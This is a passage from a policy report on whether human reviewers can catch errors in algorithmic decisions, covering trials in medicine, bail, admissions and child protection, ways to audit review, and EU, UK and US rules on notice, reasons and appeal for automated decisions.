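The product did not exist, and a real tool might be wrong less than 30% of the time. A lower error rate could reduce the problem by giving fewer patients bad suggestions, but it could also make it worse if radiologists who rarely saw a mistake stopped looking for one. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also reports much less automation bias among more senior trainees in breast imaging, but only 20 trainees took part.

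Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some doctors a language model in addition to their usual resources and others only the usual resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score among the 50 participants was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who did not have it. Some doctors may have rejected correct answers, and others may never have asked the questions that would have produced them. The scores do not show how often each happened, but a course that only taught these doctors to be more suspicious of the model probably would not have helped.

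### Judges given risk scores

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested algorithmic advice on real bail decisions. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, judicial officers saw the Public Safety Assessment in a randomly chosen half of hearings. The tool scores a defendant's risk of missing court or committing a new crime, and a formula then recommends either cash bail or a signature bond, which releases the defendant without payment.

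Imai and colleagues published an early analysis in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) used interim data on 1,891 first arrests to compare the judge alone, the judge with the tool and the tool alone. For hearings in which the judge saw no recommendation, the researchers worked out what the recommendation would have been.

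| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and tool agreed | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Tool recommended cash bail, judge chose a signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Tool recommended a signature bond, judge chose cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Seeing the tool's recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by only 5.6 points, and the judge would have made most of the matching decisions anyway. An auditor who had only the right-hand column could not see this and might conclude that the judge followed the tool three-quarters of the time.

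The recommendations did not detectably change how often the judge's decisions were wrong. The tool alone would have demanded cash from more defendants who would have behaved well without it. If demanding cash unnecessarily is at least 1.63 times as bad as failing to require it from someone who then misses court, the judge alone did detectably better than the tool alone. In the bail research described earlier, by contrast, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. The two studies examined different tools in different places, and the interim Wisconsin data cover only one judge, as Grimon and Mills (2025) point out in *Better Together?*.

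The final results, reported by Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, show that the scores influenced some decisions. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the tool was available, compared with 58% when it was not. But 28% of all defendants committed a new crime when the tool was available and 27% when it was not, and missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness did not change significantly.

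Griffin and colleagues think the most likely reasons are that the scores poorly separated risky defendants from safe ones in Dane County, and that bail changed few people's behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on low cash bail. Because the bail decision had so little effect on these outcomes, no reviewer could have improved them much, and the trial is therefore weak evidence against human review in general.

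Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, also found at most modest effects on judges' bail and sentencing decisions and no sign of over-reliance. In Virginia, the influence of sentencing recommendations declined over time. But the average effect can be small even when the effect on defendants near the threshold is large. The bail researchers, for example, found that release rates dropped sharply where a recommendation switched to detention. The form of the advice may also partly explain why these results differ from those of the medical experiments. The doctors in Pakistan could read a proposed diagnosis, while judges got numbers and a recommendation on a question they already decided every day.

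### Admissions officers and arbitrary scores

If several equally accurate models disagree about someone, the choice of model might decide her case even when a human makes the final decision. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested this with 19,545 applications to a selective American university. They trained two models to predict admission, one on a single year of past applications and the other on two years. The models were about equally accurate but gave 73.2% of applicants different scores on a scale of 1 to 10. Admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random, beside each application and did not know which model had produced it.

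Among the applicants on whom the models disagreed, about 4.0% got in when officers saw the lower score and 4.4% when they saw the higher one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Larger gaps between the two scores did not produce consistently larger effects. Showing officers the higher score also did not help applicants who had a 9 or 10 from at least one model, and whose chances of admission were much better to begin with.

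The result is reassuring but does not rule out a moderate effect. The plausible range runs from a loss of 0.2 percentage points to a gain of 1.1. Since only 4.0% got in with the lower score, a gain of 1.1 points would mean about a quarter more admissions. The experiment also does not show that the officers chose well. An officer who never looked at the scores would have produced the same result, and there is no agreed correct answer to check admissions decisions against.

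The officers also worked under favourable conditions. They had the whole application, including recommendation letters that the models were not given, and no score automatically admitted or rejected anyone. A benefits reviewer who sees only a refusal and a list of reason codes has much less information to weigh against an arbitrary score.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Many governments permit algorithms only if a person oversees each decision. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and policies that call for various forms of human oversight. Green argues that most evidence shows people cannot reliably do what these policies ask of them, and that the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems. An agency can avoid defending a controversial tool by saying that a human makes the final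 decision.

Green also argues that this arrangement lets agencies and vendors shift the blame to junior staff. In the example of the 1,000 refusals, the reviewer's name would be on the 70 mistakes she missed. The agency could describe each one as her error of judgement, even though she did not design the software, choose its threshold or decide how many claims she had to read in a day.

He opposes governments removing the human and letting the software decide. He proposes *institutional oversight*, in which an agency must justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The justification would be public and would have to pass a democratic review before the agency could use the algorithm. An agency without evidence that people could oversee the algorithm could not cite human oversight as a reason to adopt it.

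Some later findings support Green's doubts. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate. They also cite Albright's research on a bail reform in Kentucky, where judges' discretion made racial disparities worse because they overrode the recommended default in favour of harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants.

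The claim that people generally cannot oversee algorithms now looks too broad, because at least one large trial has found that professionals can use a score well. That does not undermine Green's main proposal, under which agencies would still need to show that their own staff can do so. A trial like Dane County's is one way to find out. But an agency cannot gather this evidence without using the system on real people, so a sensible version of Green's rule would allow a limited trial before full approval.

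### When people add something

The large trial took place in an American child protection agency. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random selection of families, Grimon and Mills gave the teams access to a score from 1 to 20, based on past records, that predicted the risk that a child would be removed to foster care. The teams could investigate whichever families they chose and did not have to look at the score, but they consulted it in at least 73% of decisions.

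In a sample of 4,681, hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams had access to the score. Those teams investigated more of the children who later proved to be at risk and fewer of those in better health. The total number of investigations did not rise, and the teams did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores. Grimon and Mills estimate that teams with the score also did better than the score alone would have, but they had to simulate that comparison because the agency could not legally or practically let the algorithm decide by itself.

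The teams had just heard the current allegation, which was not part of the model's score. The score summarised the family's history. Notes from the teams' discussions suggest that it spared them from searching through old records and turned their attention to what had changed in the family. The gains were largest in complicated cases, including those workers had said they were unsure about. This was one agency, where workers could choose whether to use the score and discussed cases as a group, so the result may not apply to a lone reviewer checking refusals.

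Extra information helps only reviewers who can tell which parts of it matter. The bail researchers also looked for the information that had helped a few judges beat the algorithm. They added facts from case reports to a model of the judges' decisions, and according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, this helped predict the decisions of the better judges but not the weaker ones. The better judges were less likely to release defendants when there were aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The weaker judges more often jailed people with an out-of-state address, which did not predict misconduct particularly well.

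*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) explains mathematically why separate information matters. A person who treats a score as independent evidence may count the same fact twice. Suppose a reviewer thinks a claimant is as likely to be ineligible as not, odds of 1 to 1. The claimant has missed two appointments, which triples the odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. The software then gives a high score based only on the same two appointments. If the reviewer treats the score as independent evidence and triples the odds again, she reaches 9 to 1, or 90%, although she has learned nothing new.

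In the model, advice always helps when the software and the person share little information, even if the person ignores the overlap. When they share a moderate amount, the person counts the shared information twice. Advice from weak software then makes the person's decisions worse, and it is best to withhold it. Only sufficiently accurate software makes up for the harm from double counting. This result is theoretical and depends on how people combine evidence, but it gives an agency a reason to tell reviewers exactly which facts went into a score.

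### Designing the review

The evidence is strongest for giving reviewers access to facts that the software lacks. In a benefits case, that means the whole file and a way to contact the claimant, since the missing fact may not be in the file. When experts see only the inputs a formula uses, they have usually done no better than the formula in studies since the 1950s. None of the trials above tested phoning the claimant, but asking her why she missed an appointment is an obvious way to find out.

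A reviewer can also make a provisional decision before she sees the software's answer. Experiments with judges have found *anchoring*, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have already seen. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes an aid that made suggestions while doctors were still forming their ideas. It mentions a sign of over-reliance, but this does not show that the timing caused it. The trials above did not test whether deciding first reduces undue reliance. Deciding first also takes longer, and it could lose the benefit seen in child protection, where the score helped workers direct their attention. An agency could compromise by showing reviewers a summary of the records at the start and the recommendation only after they have written down a view.

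Direct evidence supports showing reviewers how reliable each recommendation is. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training assessed six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a numerical rating of the recommendation's reliability with a traffic-light signal. Three language models from different families produced the ratings. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

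The trial tested the two cues together, so either might account for the gain. Other models may also be better at spotting errors a researcher has inserted than errors they would make themselves. If all the models shared an error, it would get a green signal, and the doctor might check less carefully than she would with no signal. Written explanations are a less promising remedy because, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, they do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

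The same review reports that people defer more to a system when its output is harder to check, which is a good reason to give reviewers enough time. In Goh and colleagues' experiment, doctors spent about nine minutes on each written case. At that rate, one person would need 150 hours to review 1,000 refusals, compared with just over eight hours at 30 seconds each. A rule requiring clinicians to review refusals, such as Medicare's, does not by itself ensure that they have time to read the records. None of these trials varied the time available, and the child protection teams improved their decisions with only minutes per family, so no particular number of minutes guarantees a good review.

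Reviewers also need authority to depart from the software without asking permission, as the child protection teams had. But requiring approval does not always stop people from overriding the software. Lee and colleagues cite research by De-Arteaga and colleagues on hotline workers who were less likely to follow a recommendation based on an incorrectly calculated score, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Kentucky's experience is a reason to record which reviewers depart from the software, in which direction and in whose cases. An agency could let a reviewer grant a claim the software refused alone, but require a second opinion before she makes any decision harsher than the software's.

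Incentives can still discourage reviewers from changing outcomes. Suppose upholding a refusal takes 5 minutes, but overturning one takes 25 because the reviewer has to write a memo. Each time she overturns a refusal, she loses enough time to uphold four others, and she will look slow if her manager counts completed cases. Requiring a short written reason for every decision, including decisions to uphold, would remove much of the difference in time.

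Feedback may matter more than pay. Researchers who compare people with risk tools often pay participants for accuracy, yet the participants still sometimes do worse than the tool. In the experiment mentioned earlier, the untrained people who matched COMPAS also learned immediately whether each prediction was right. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that people were considerably less accurate in studies without immediate feedback. A benefits agency cannot give immediate feedback, but it can tell reviewers which of their decisions were later reversed on appeal or found wrong in a random audit.

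### Measuring whether the review works

An auditor can start with the time spent on each case, because the software usually records it. If the typical review lasts 20 seconds and the file contains 30 pages, most reviewers are not reading the whole file. The auditor should look at the full distribution of times, since a few long reviews can raise the average and hide hundreds of very short ones. The auditor should also check which documents the reviewer opened, because a long review may only mean that she left the file open during lunch. A short review may be adequate if the claim was plainly a duplicate.

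Override rates are just as easy to collect. *Local validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota* (Zottola, Desmarais and Chen, 2025) advises courts to clarify their override procedures and monitor the effect of overrides. A very low override rate can prove that a review is failing. Suppose a random audit shows that 100 in every 1,000 of an agency's refusals are wrong, but its reviewers overturn only 5 in every 1,000. Even if all five reversals are justified, the reviewers have caught only 5 of the 100 wrong refusals. In general, the share of wrong refusals that reviewers catch cannot exceed the override rate divided by the error rate.

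A higher override rate does not prove that the review is working. The first office below has the reviewer from the opening example, and the second picks its overrides at random.

| | Careful office | Random office |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals overturned, out of 1,000 | 48 | 48 |
| Wrong refusals corrected | 30 | 5 |
| Correct refusals overturned | 18 | 43 |
| Mistakes remaining | 88 | 138 |

Both offices have an override rate of 4.8%, but the one that overrides at random ends up with more mistakes than before the review. An auditor can tell them apart only by having someone independent re-examine a sample of both the overturned and the upheld refusals.

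Agreement rates can mislead in a similar way if the software nearly always recommends the same thing. The Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* covers 251,917 court appearances between 2021 and 2023, and the city's tool recommended release without conditions in 88% of them. A judge who released everybody without conditions and never looked at the tool would appear to follow it 88% of the time.

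The most informative test is to plant errors, as the medical researchers did. The agency mixes files with known answers into reviewers' ordinary work and counts how many of the wrong refusals they catch. If they catch 15 of 50, the catch rate is 30%, with a plausible range of about 19% to 44%. The test should also include correct refusals, because a reviewer who overturned everything would catch every planted error.

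The errors in the planted files have to resemble the mistakes that matter. A misspelt name or an impossible date only tests proofreading. A better test is a file whose entries are all accurate but which includes a letter on page 14 that changes what they mean. Planted errors should also be rare. Half the cases in the medical trials contained one, and people who expect a mistake in every second file will look harder than people who expect one in ten. The agency can tell staff that it runs such tests without telling them which files are tests. Closed or invented cases are safest because no claimant is waiting for a decision on them.

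Planted errors can also show why a review is failing. The agency can hide the software's decision in a random half of the test files. If reviewers catch 60% of the mistakes when the decision is hidden and 30% when they can see it, the decision is swaying them, and they should record their own view before seeing it. If they catch 30% either way, hiding the decision will not help, and they probably need more time, better training or facts missing from the file.

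## Notice, reasons and appeal in current law

In many systems, reviewers can correct a wrong refusal only if the person refused complains. To complain usefully, they have to know that software was involved, what it relied on and where to send any facts it missed.

Five sets of rules give people some rights to notice, reasons or appeal. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data, and the EU AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems. The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but loosened the part on automated decisions in its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. In the United States, Colorado passed SB 26-189 in May 2026, and California has issued rules under its consumer privacy law.

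| | Applies from | Notice | Reasons | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | 2018 | That a decision is fully automated | The logic and consequences, on request | Yes for contracts and consent, otherwise depends on national law |
| AI Act, listed high-risk uses | 2 December 2027 | That a system decides or helps to decide | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Staff must oversee the system, but nobody can demand a review |
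| UK rules | 5 February 2026 | That a decision is fully automated | Information about the decision | Yes |
| Colorado | 1 January 2027 | The technology's role, within 30 days of a bad outcome | The same description | If "commercially reasonable" |
| California | 1 January 2027 | Before the business uses the system | The logic and the outcome, on request | Through an appeal, if the business offers one in place of an opt-out |

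In December 2026, then, only the GDPR and the UK rules are fully in use.

### Decisions with no human involvement

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for a person or affect her in a similarly significant way. Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect, and the regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online loan application as an example of a similarly significant one. According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), an organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if she explicitly consents.

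Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must also contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 does not list them. A benefits claimant's right to a human reviewer may therefore depend on the national law that allowed the automation.

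Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017 require more than a token review for human involvement to count. Otherwise, the word "solely" would be easy to evade with a click by an employee. The Court of Justice of the European Union closed another gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells lenders a score for each borrower. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA gave her only a general outline and argued that the lender made the decisions.

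The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The lender could not explain a score it did not calculate, and without this ruling SCHUFA, which could explain it, would have had no duty to do so.

It is harder to tell when someone draws strongly on a score. In the SCHUFA case, a low score led to refusal almost every time, which is persuasive evidence of reliance in lending. But agreement does not always show reliance. In the Wisconsin bail trial, the judge agreed with the tool almost as often when its recommendation was hidden. To prove that an official relied on a score, a claimant would ideally compare decisions made with and without it, but she will rarely have the data.

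### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, mainly for breaking Article 22. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers' accounts when it detected possible fraud or when customer ratings were too low. The authority found that the software also blocked accounts permanently if ratings stayed low. Blocked drivers could not earn money through Uber. Uber has stopped the practices but has appealed, so no court has yet confirmed the authority's view.

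According to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French regulator, the decisions to block drivers counted as automated because of the "complete absence of human intervention", and they affected drivers significantly because a blocked driver loses income. Even a temporary suspension could therefore fall under Article 22.

Uber disputes some of the facts. According to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says that it never automated permanent deactivations, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that drivers could challenge them. Uber also called the fine disproportionate, arguing that few drivers were affected, and said it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That figure does not include drivers suspended over suspected fraud.

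Letting people challenge a decision afterwards is a weak defence to the claim that no human was involved in making it. If software blocks a driver's account on Monday and an employee restores it on Wednesday, the decision that kept him from earning for two days was still made by software alone. Article 22 treats the right to contest as a safeguard for automated decisions that are otherwise lawful, so a decision is still automated even if the person can contest it.

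The appeal may not settle how much human involvement is enough, because the authority found no human involvement at all. A harder case would be an employee who approves each suspension after a 20-second glance. According to the National Law Review, routinely approving a system's recommendations will probably not be enough. Records of how long reviewers spend on each case, and tests of whether they catch planted errors, would give a regulator better evidence than a job description.

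### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed new wording for Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces the proposed wording. Article 22 currently gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions, with three exceptions. The new wording would replace that right with permission to make such decisions in the same three cases. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this moved the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

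A second change, which might have mattered more in practice, would have let an organisation rely on the contract exception "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means." A lender with enough staff to read every application could still have argued that automatic refusals were necessary for its contracts. Applicants would have kept the right to human intervention afterwards.

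National governments, negotiating through the Council of the EU, seem to have resisted changes to Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that the changes to the article's structure appeared to be gone from the Council's first compromise. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* described a later draft whose introductory text again gave people a right not to be subject to automated processing, with exceptions. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* lists no change to Article 22 among its main points.

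None of this is law yet, so the existing wording of Article 22 remains in force. Talks with the European Parliament start only once the Parliament has its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The Parliament could still bring back some of the Commission's version.

### Notice that a system was used

The GDPR requires an organisation to tell people about fully automated decisions when it collects their data, and again if they ask. The first notice usually comes in a privacy policy, perhaps months before the decision, when the person has no reason to care. According to Dechert's *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026), the UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, considers that general information, or a reference to another company's privacy policy, is unlikely to be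 enough for job applicants. It said this in draft guidance, which was open for comment until 29 May 2026.

These duties do not cover the many systems that only advise a human. A defendant might never learn that the judge saw a risk score, or a claimant that the caseworker saw a fraud flag. Article 26(11) of the AI Act goes further and requires organisations to tell people when they use a listed high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Law enforcement follows separate rules.

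Colorado's law also covers systems that "materially influence" a decision. Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) explains that a business must send a plain-language description of the technology's role within 30 days of a decision that goes against the person. California requires businesses to give notice before they use the technology, early enough for the person to opt out where that right applies.

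An early notice helps someone who would prefer a human decision-maker from the start, but a person who is refused needs a notice that comes with the refusal. Colorado's 30-day deadline for sending that notice can be too long. If she has 30 days to appeal, the business could meet the deadline by sending the notice on the day her time runs out.

### Reasons

Whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation was disputed for years. Its introductory text, which is not binding, mentions one, but Article 22 does not. Article 15 does let a person request "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company.

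A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in terms she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims a trade secret has to submit the information to the authority or court, which weighs the secret against the person's right to an explanation. In May 2025 an Austrian court applied the ruling and ordered a credit agency to supply the information within four weeks. Eric Loomis, who challenged his COMPAS score in Wisconsin, had no comparable procedure for overcoming the vendor's trade secret claim.

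Article 86 of the AI Act provides a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. It applies even when a human made the decision with the system's help, but only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. It does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

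Two older laws are more specific. American lenders must state the principal reasons for refusing credit, and saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough. Since 2016, France has required public bodies to disclose on request how far an algorithm contributed to a decision, which data it used and, where appropriate, how it weighted the factors in that person's case. The French rule applies even when the system only supports an official's decision.

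An explanation can help someone notice a missing fact if that fact changes the meaning of something the system counted. A defendant who learns that two missed hearings raised her score can reply that she was in hospital. But an explanation lists only what the system used. Patients with liver disease could receive a perfect account of all 28 inputs to the transplant formula, and it would not mention that the formula left out quality of life. Explanations of how different data would have changed the result have the same limit, because they vary only the data the system already has.

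Even a revealing explanation may not change the outcome. Sarah Meredith learned how heavily the formula counted her age against her, but she had nobody to appeal to. The legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued in 2017 that people harmed by an automated decision usually want a remedy more than an explanation.

### Correcting the record

Article 16 of the GDPR gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected. Californians already have a similar right, and Colorado's law gives one to people who have had a decision go against them. Correction works well when a blood result was mistyped or someone else's debt appears on a person's record, but it does little when accurate data lead to a decision that doesn't fit the person.

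Article 16 also lets people complete incomplete data, including by adding a statement. The defendant could use it to add her hospital stay to the record of missed hearings. The addition might still not affect the software's output, since most models accept only fixed inputs. An organisation that receives such a statement should therefore treat it as a request for human review, even if the person does not explicitly ask for it.

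### Human review

Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act deal with oversight inside the organisation. Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, and disregard or reverse it. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

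These requirements are sensible, but awareness offers only modest protection, as the trial with AI-trained doctors in Pakistan showed. The two articles also don't let someone who has been refused demand that one of these overseers look at her case.

Regulation 2026/1744 postponed the main duties for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including those in Articles 14 and 26, to 2 December 2027. It is less clear whether Article 86 already applies. A claimant could argue that it does, because it sits in a different chapter of the Act. The organisation would reply that Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and that the rules defining those systems have also been postponed. Until a court decides, the GDPR is the safer basis for seeking an explanation.

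Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) explains that under UK law a company can now justify an automated decision by its own legitimate interests, which EU law does not allow. The company must tell people about the decision and let them contest it and have a human review it. The law firm thinks Uber's process might still have been unlawful in Britain. The regulator's research with employers found that human involvement in hiring needs to be more consistent.

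In Colorado, an affected person can request "meaningful human review and reconsideration", but only to the extent that it is commercially reasonable. Suppose an employer's software rejects 20,000 job applicants, 2,000 of them ask for a review, and each review takes 15 minutes. The employer could argue that 500 hours of staff time is commercially unreasonable, although the total is high mainly because it rejected so many people automatically. A fairer test would compare the time each review takes with the harm a wrong decision does to the person. By that test, refusing someone a home would nearly always justify a 15-minute review.

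A court order also limits enforcement in Colorado. A company had challenged the state's earlier AI law, and the federal Department of Justice joined the case. On 27 April 2026 the court approved an agreed order under which the state's attorney general cannot act against businesses for violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on a request to block the law. The challenger must make that request within 28 days of the state adopting its final regulations. If Colorado adopted them on 15 January 2027, the request came on 12 February and the court ruled on 1 June, the attorney general could not act on violations that occurred before 16 June. The law would still have been in force since 1 January, but businesses would have had less reason to obey it.

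California's rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. According to Legal 500's summary, a business can avoid the rules if a reviewer understands the output, considers other relevant information and has authority to change the decision. That gives businesses a good reason to appoint capable reviewers. But like the AI Act, the test does not require evidence that reviewers catch mistakes, and it sets no minimum time for each case.

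### A changed decision

These rules require an organisation to reconsider its decision, but it may lawfully reach the same answer. A person who wants somebody else to replace the decision usually has to use the ordinary appeal for that kind of case, such as an appeal to a benefits tribunal.

The deadline for an appeal can pass before the explanation arrives. Under the GDPR, an organisation has a month to answer a request for information and can extend that by two months for complex requests. Someone with 30 days to appeal should appeal first and add her arguments once she has the explanation.

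The Digital Omnibus could affect this use of the GDPR too. The Commission wanted to let organisations refuse requests made for purposes other than protecting the person's data, which might have included requests from applicants gathering evidence for an appeal. The Council's version looks narrower and should not let organisations refuse a one-off request from a rejected applicant. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the organisation would have to demonstrate "an abusive intention", for example when somebody sends many near-identical requests solely to cause harm.

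People can also seek compensation. Sterling reports that PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the Uber drivers, is preparing a class action. Compensation may help a driver who lost a month's income in 2021, but it comes years too late for someone who lost her home.

### Gaps in health care and public services

Health data gets extra protection in Europe. The GDPR allows fully automated decisions to use it only with the person's explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest. The UK kept stricter rules for sensitive data, so its looser rules do not cover decisions based even partly on health records.

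The AI Act's list of high-risk uses covers public bodies' decisions about who can get benefits or health care, health insurance pricing, emergency triage, and asylum and visa applications. EU law usually treats diagnostic software as a medical device, and the oversight duties for high-risk products of that kind begin on 2 August 2028. But the Act's rights to notice and an explanation, in Articles 26(11) and 86, apply only to the listed uses. A patient whose scan a program misreads may therefore have neither right under the Act.

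Police work and criminal prosecution fall under a separate EU directive, not the GDPR, and that directive sets its own limits on automated decisions. Public bodies that the GDPR does cover will usually rely on a law that authorises the automation, so the protection people get depends on what that law provides.

California's privacy law has wider gaps. It covers for-profit businesses above a certain size, so it does not apply to public agencies or, in general, to charitable hospitals. It also exempts medical records that health privacy laws already protect. The rules list health care among significant decisions, but many treatment decisions will fall outside them. Much of the language in Colorado's statute concerns businesses and consumers, so a hospital patient or benefits claimant there would need to check its definitions and exclusions before relying on it.

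### How many mistakes an appeal corrects

When people must invoke a right to review, reviewers can correct only the mistakes made about those who do. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 1,000 people, 5% of them ask for a review, and reviewers correct 60% of the cases they see. The agency corrects 30 decisions and leaves 970 wrong. Even if reviewers corrected every case they saw, the agency would correct only 50. If 20% of the people asked and reviewers still corrected 60% of cases, it would correct 120.

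The agency might still report that 60% of justified complaints succeed. When few people complain, as in Medicare's private plans, a high success rate is a warning, because many of those who didn't complain might also have won.

An agency can use a successful appeal to find other cases with the same error. Suppose ten of the 30 corrected cases involved a final redundancy payment that the software had counted as regular income. The agency could search its other refusals for the same kind of payment and reopen them without waiting for anyone to ask. If it found and corrected 200, the search would help more people than all the reviews did. Reviewers need to record why each decision was wrong, because a count of reversals would not show that they shared a cause.

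### A notice for a refused applicant

Better notices may also persuade more people to ask. The example below is for an invented city fund that gives emergency rent grants, and all the figures are invented too.

> 1 December 2026
>
> We have refused your application for an emergency rent grant. You can ask us to look at it again, and you do not have to prove that we made a mistake. Please contact us by 15 January 2027.
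>
> We used software to estimate how likely you are to lose your home in the next six months without a grant. The estimate was 34%. We normally give grants when it is 50% or more. A caseworker read your form and agreed with the refusal. She did not speak to you.
>
> Two things lowered the estimate most. Your payslips from August to October show an average income of €2,100 a month, and your landlord told us that you do not owe any rent. With an income of €1,500 and everything else the same, the estimate would have been 55%.
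>
> The software had no information about:
>
> - a job that has ended, or changes to your pay since 31 October
> - illness, disability or pregnancy
> - a notice telling you to leave your home
> - money you spend caring for someone else.
>
> If any of these applies to you, or if we have missed something else, please tell us by phone, by email or at our office. A photo of a letter is enough to start. If you have no documents, we will help you get them.
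>
> A different caseworker will speak to you and read your whole file. She can give you the grant without asking anyone's permission. She will decide within ten working days, or within two if you have been told to leave your home.
>
> If you still disagree, you can appeal to the housing tribunal. The tribunal's form and deadline are on the back of this letter. Asking us to look again does not extend that deadline.

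The list of facts the software does not have is the most important part of the notice. Suppose the applicant lost her job on 20 November. Her payslips are accurate, so correcting the record would not help her. She might conclude from the reasons alone that she earned too much. With the list, she can see that losing her job, which she may have thought irrelevant, could change the decision. The agency can write the list by comparing the software's inputs with the reasons earlier appeals succeeded.

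The income figure shows that her earnings mattered, in the way the Dun & Bradstreet ruling suggests. It may also tempt some applicants to understate their pay, but the fund can check payslips. Where checking is difficult, an agency could name the main factors without giving exact figures. It should still disclose which information the software ignores, because the reviewer will ask for evidence of any new fact.

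The letter also tells the applicant that the caseworker did not speak to her. A phrase such as "following a careful review" would sound better, but it might lead her to believe that somebody had already considered the lost job.

An agency should test the letter before adopting it. It could send the new version to 1,000 refused applicants chosen at random and the old version to another 1,000, then count how many wrong refusals are corrected in each group. An increase in requests for review would not be enough to show that the letter works, because the extra requests might all come from people who were rightly refused. The agency should also telephone some of those who did not reply to find out whether they opened the letter and could read it.

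## Approving and refusing medical care

Under prior authorisation, an insurer pays for a treatment only if the doctor gets its approval first. Private insurers use it widely. Traditional Medicare, the US government's insurance for people over 65 or disabled, seldom used it until 1 January 2026, when a six-year trial began in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The trial, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, covers 13 kinds of treatment, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and, in some of the states, skin substitutes for wounds that will not heal. One technology company in each state reviews the requests with the help of AI.

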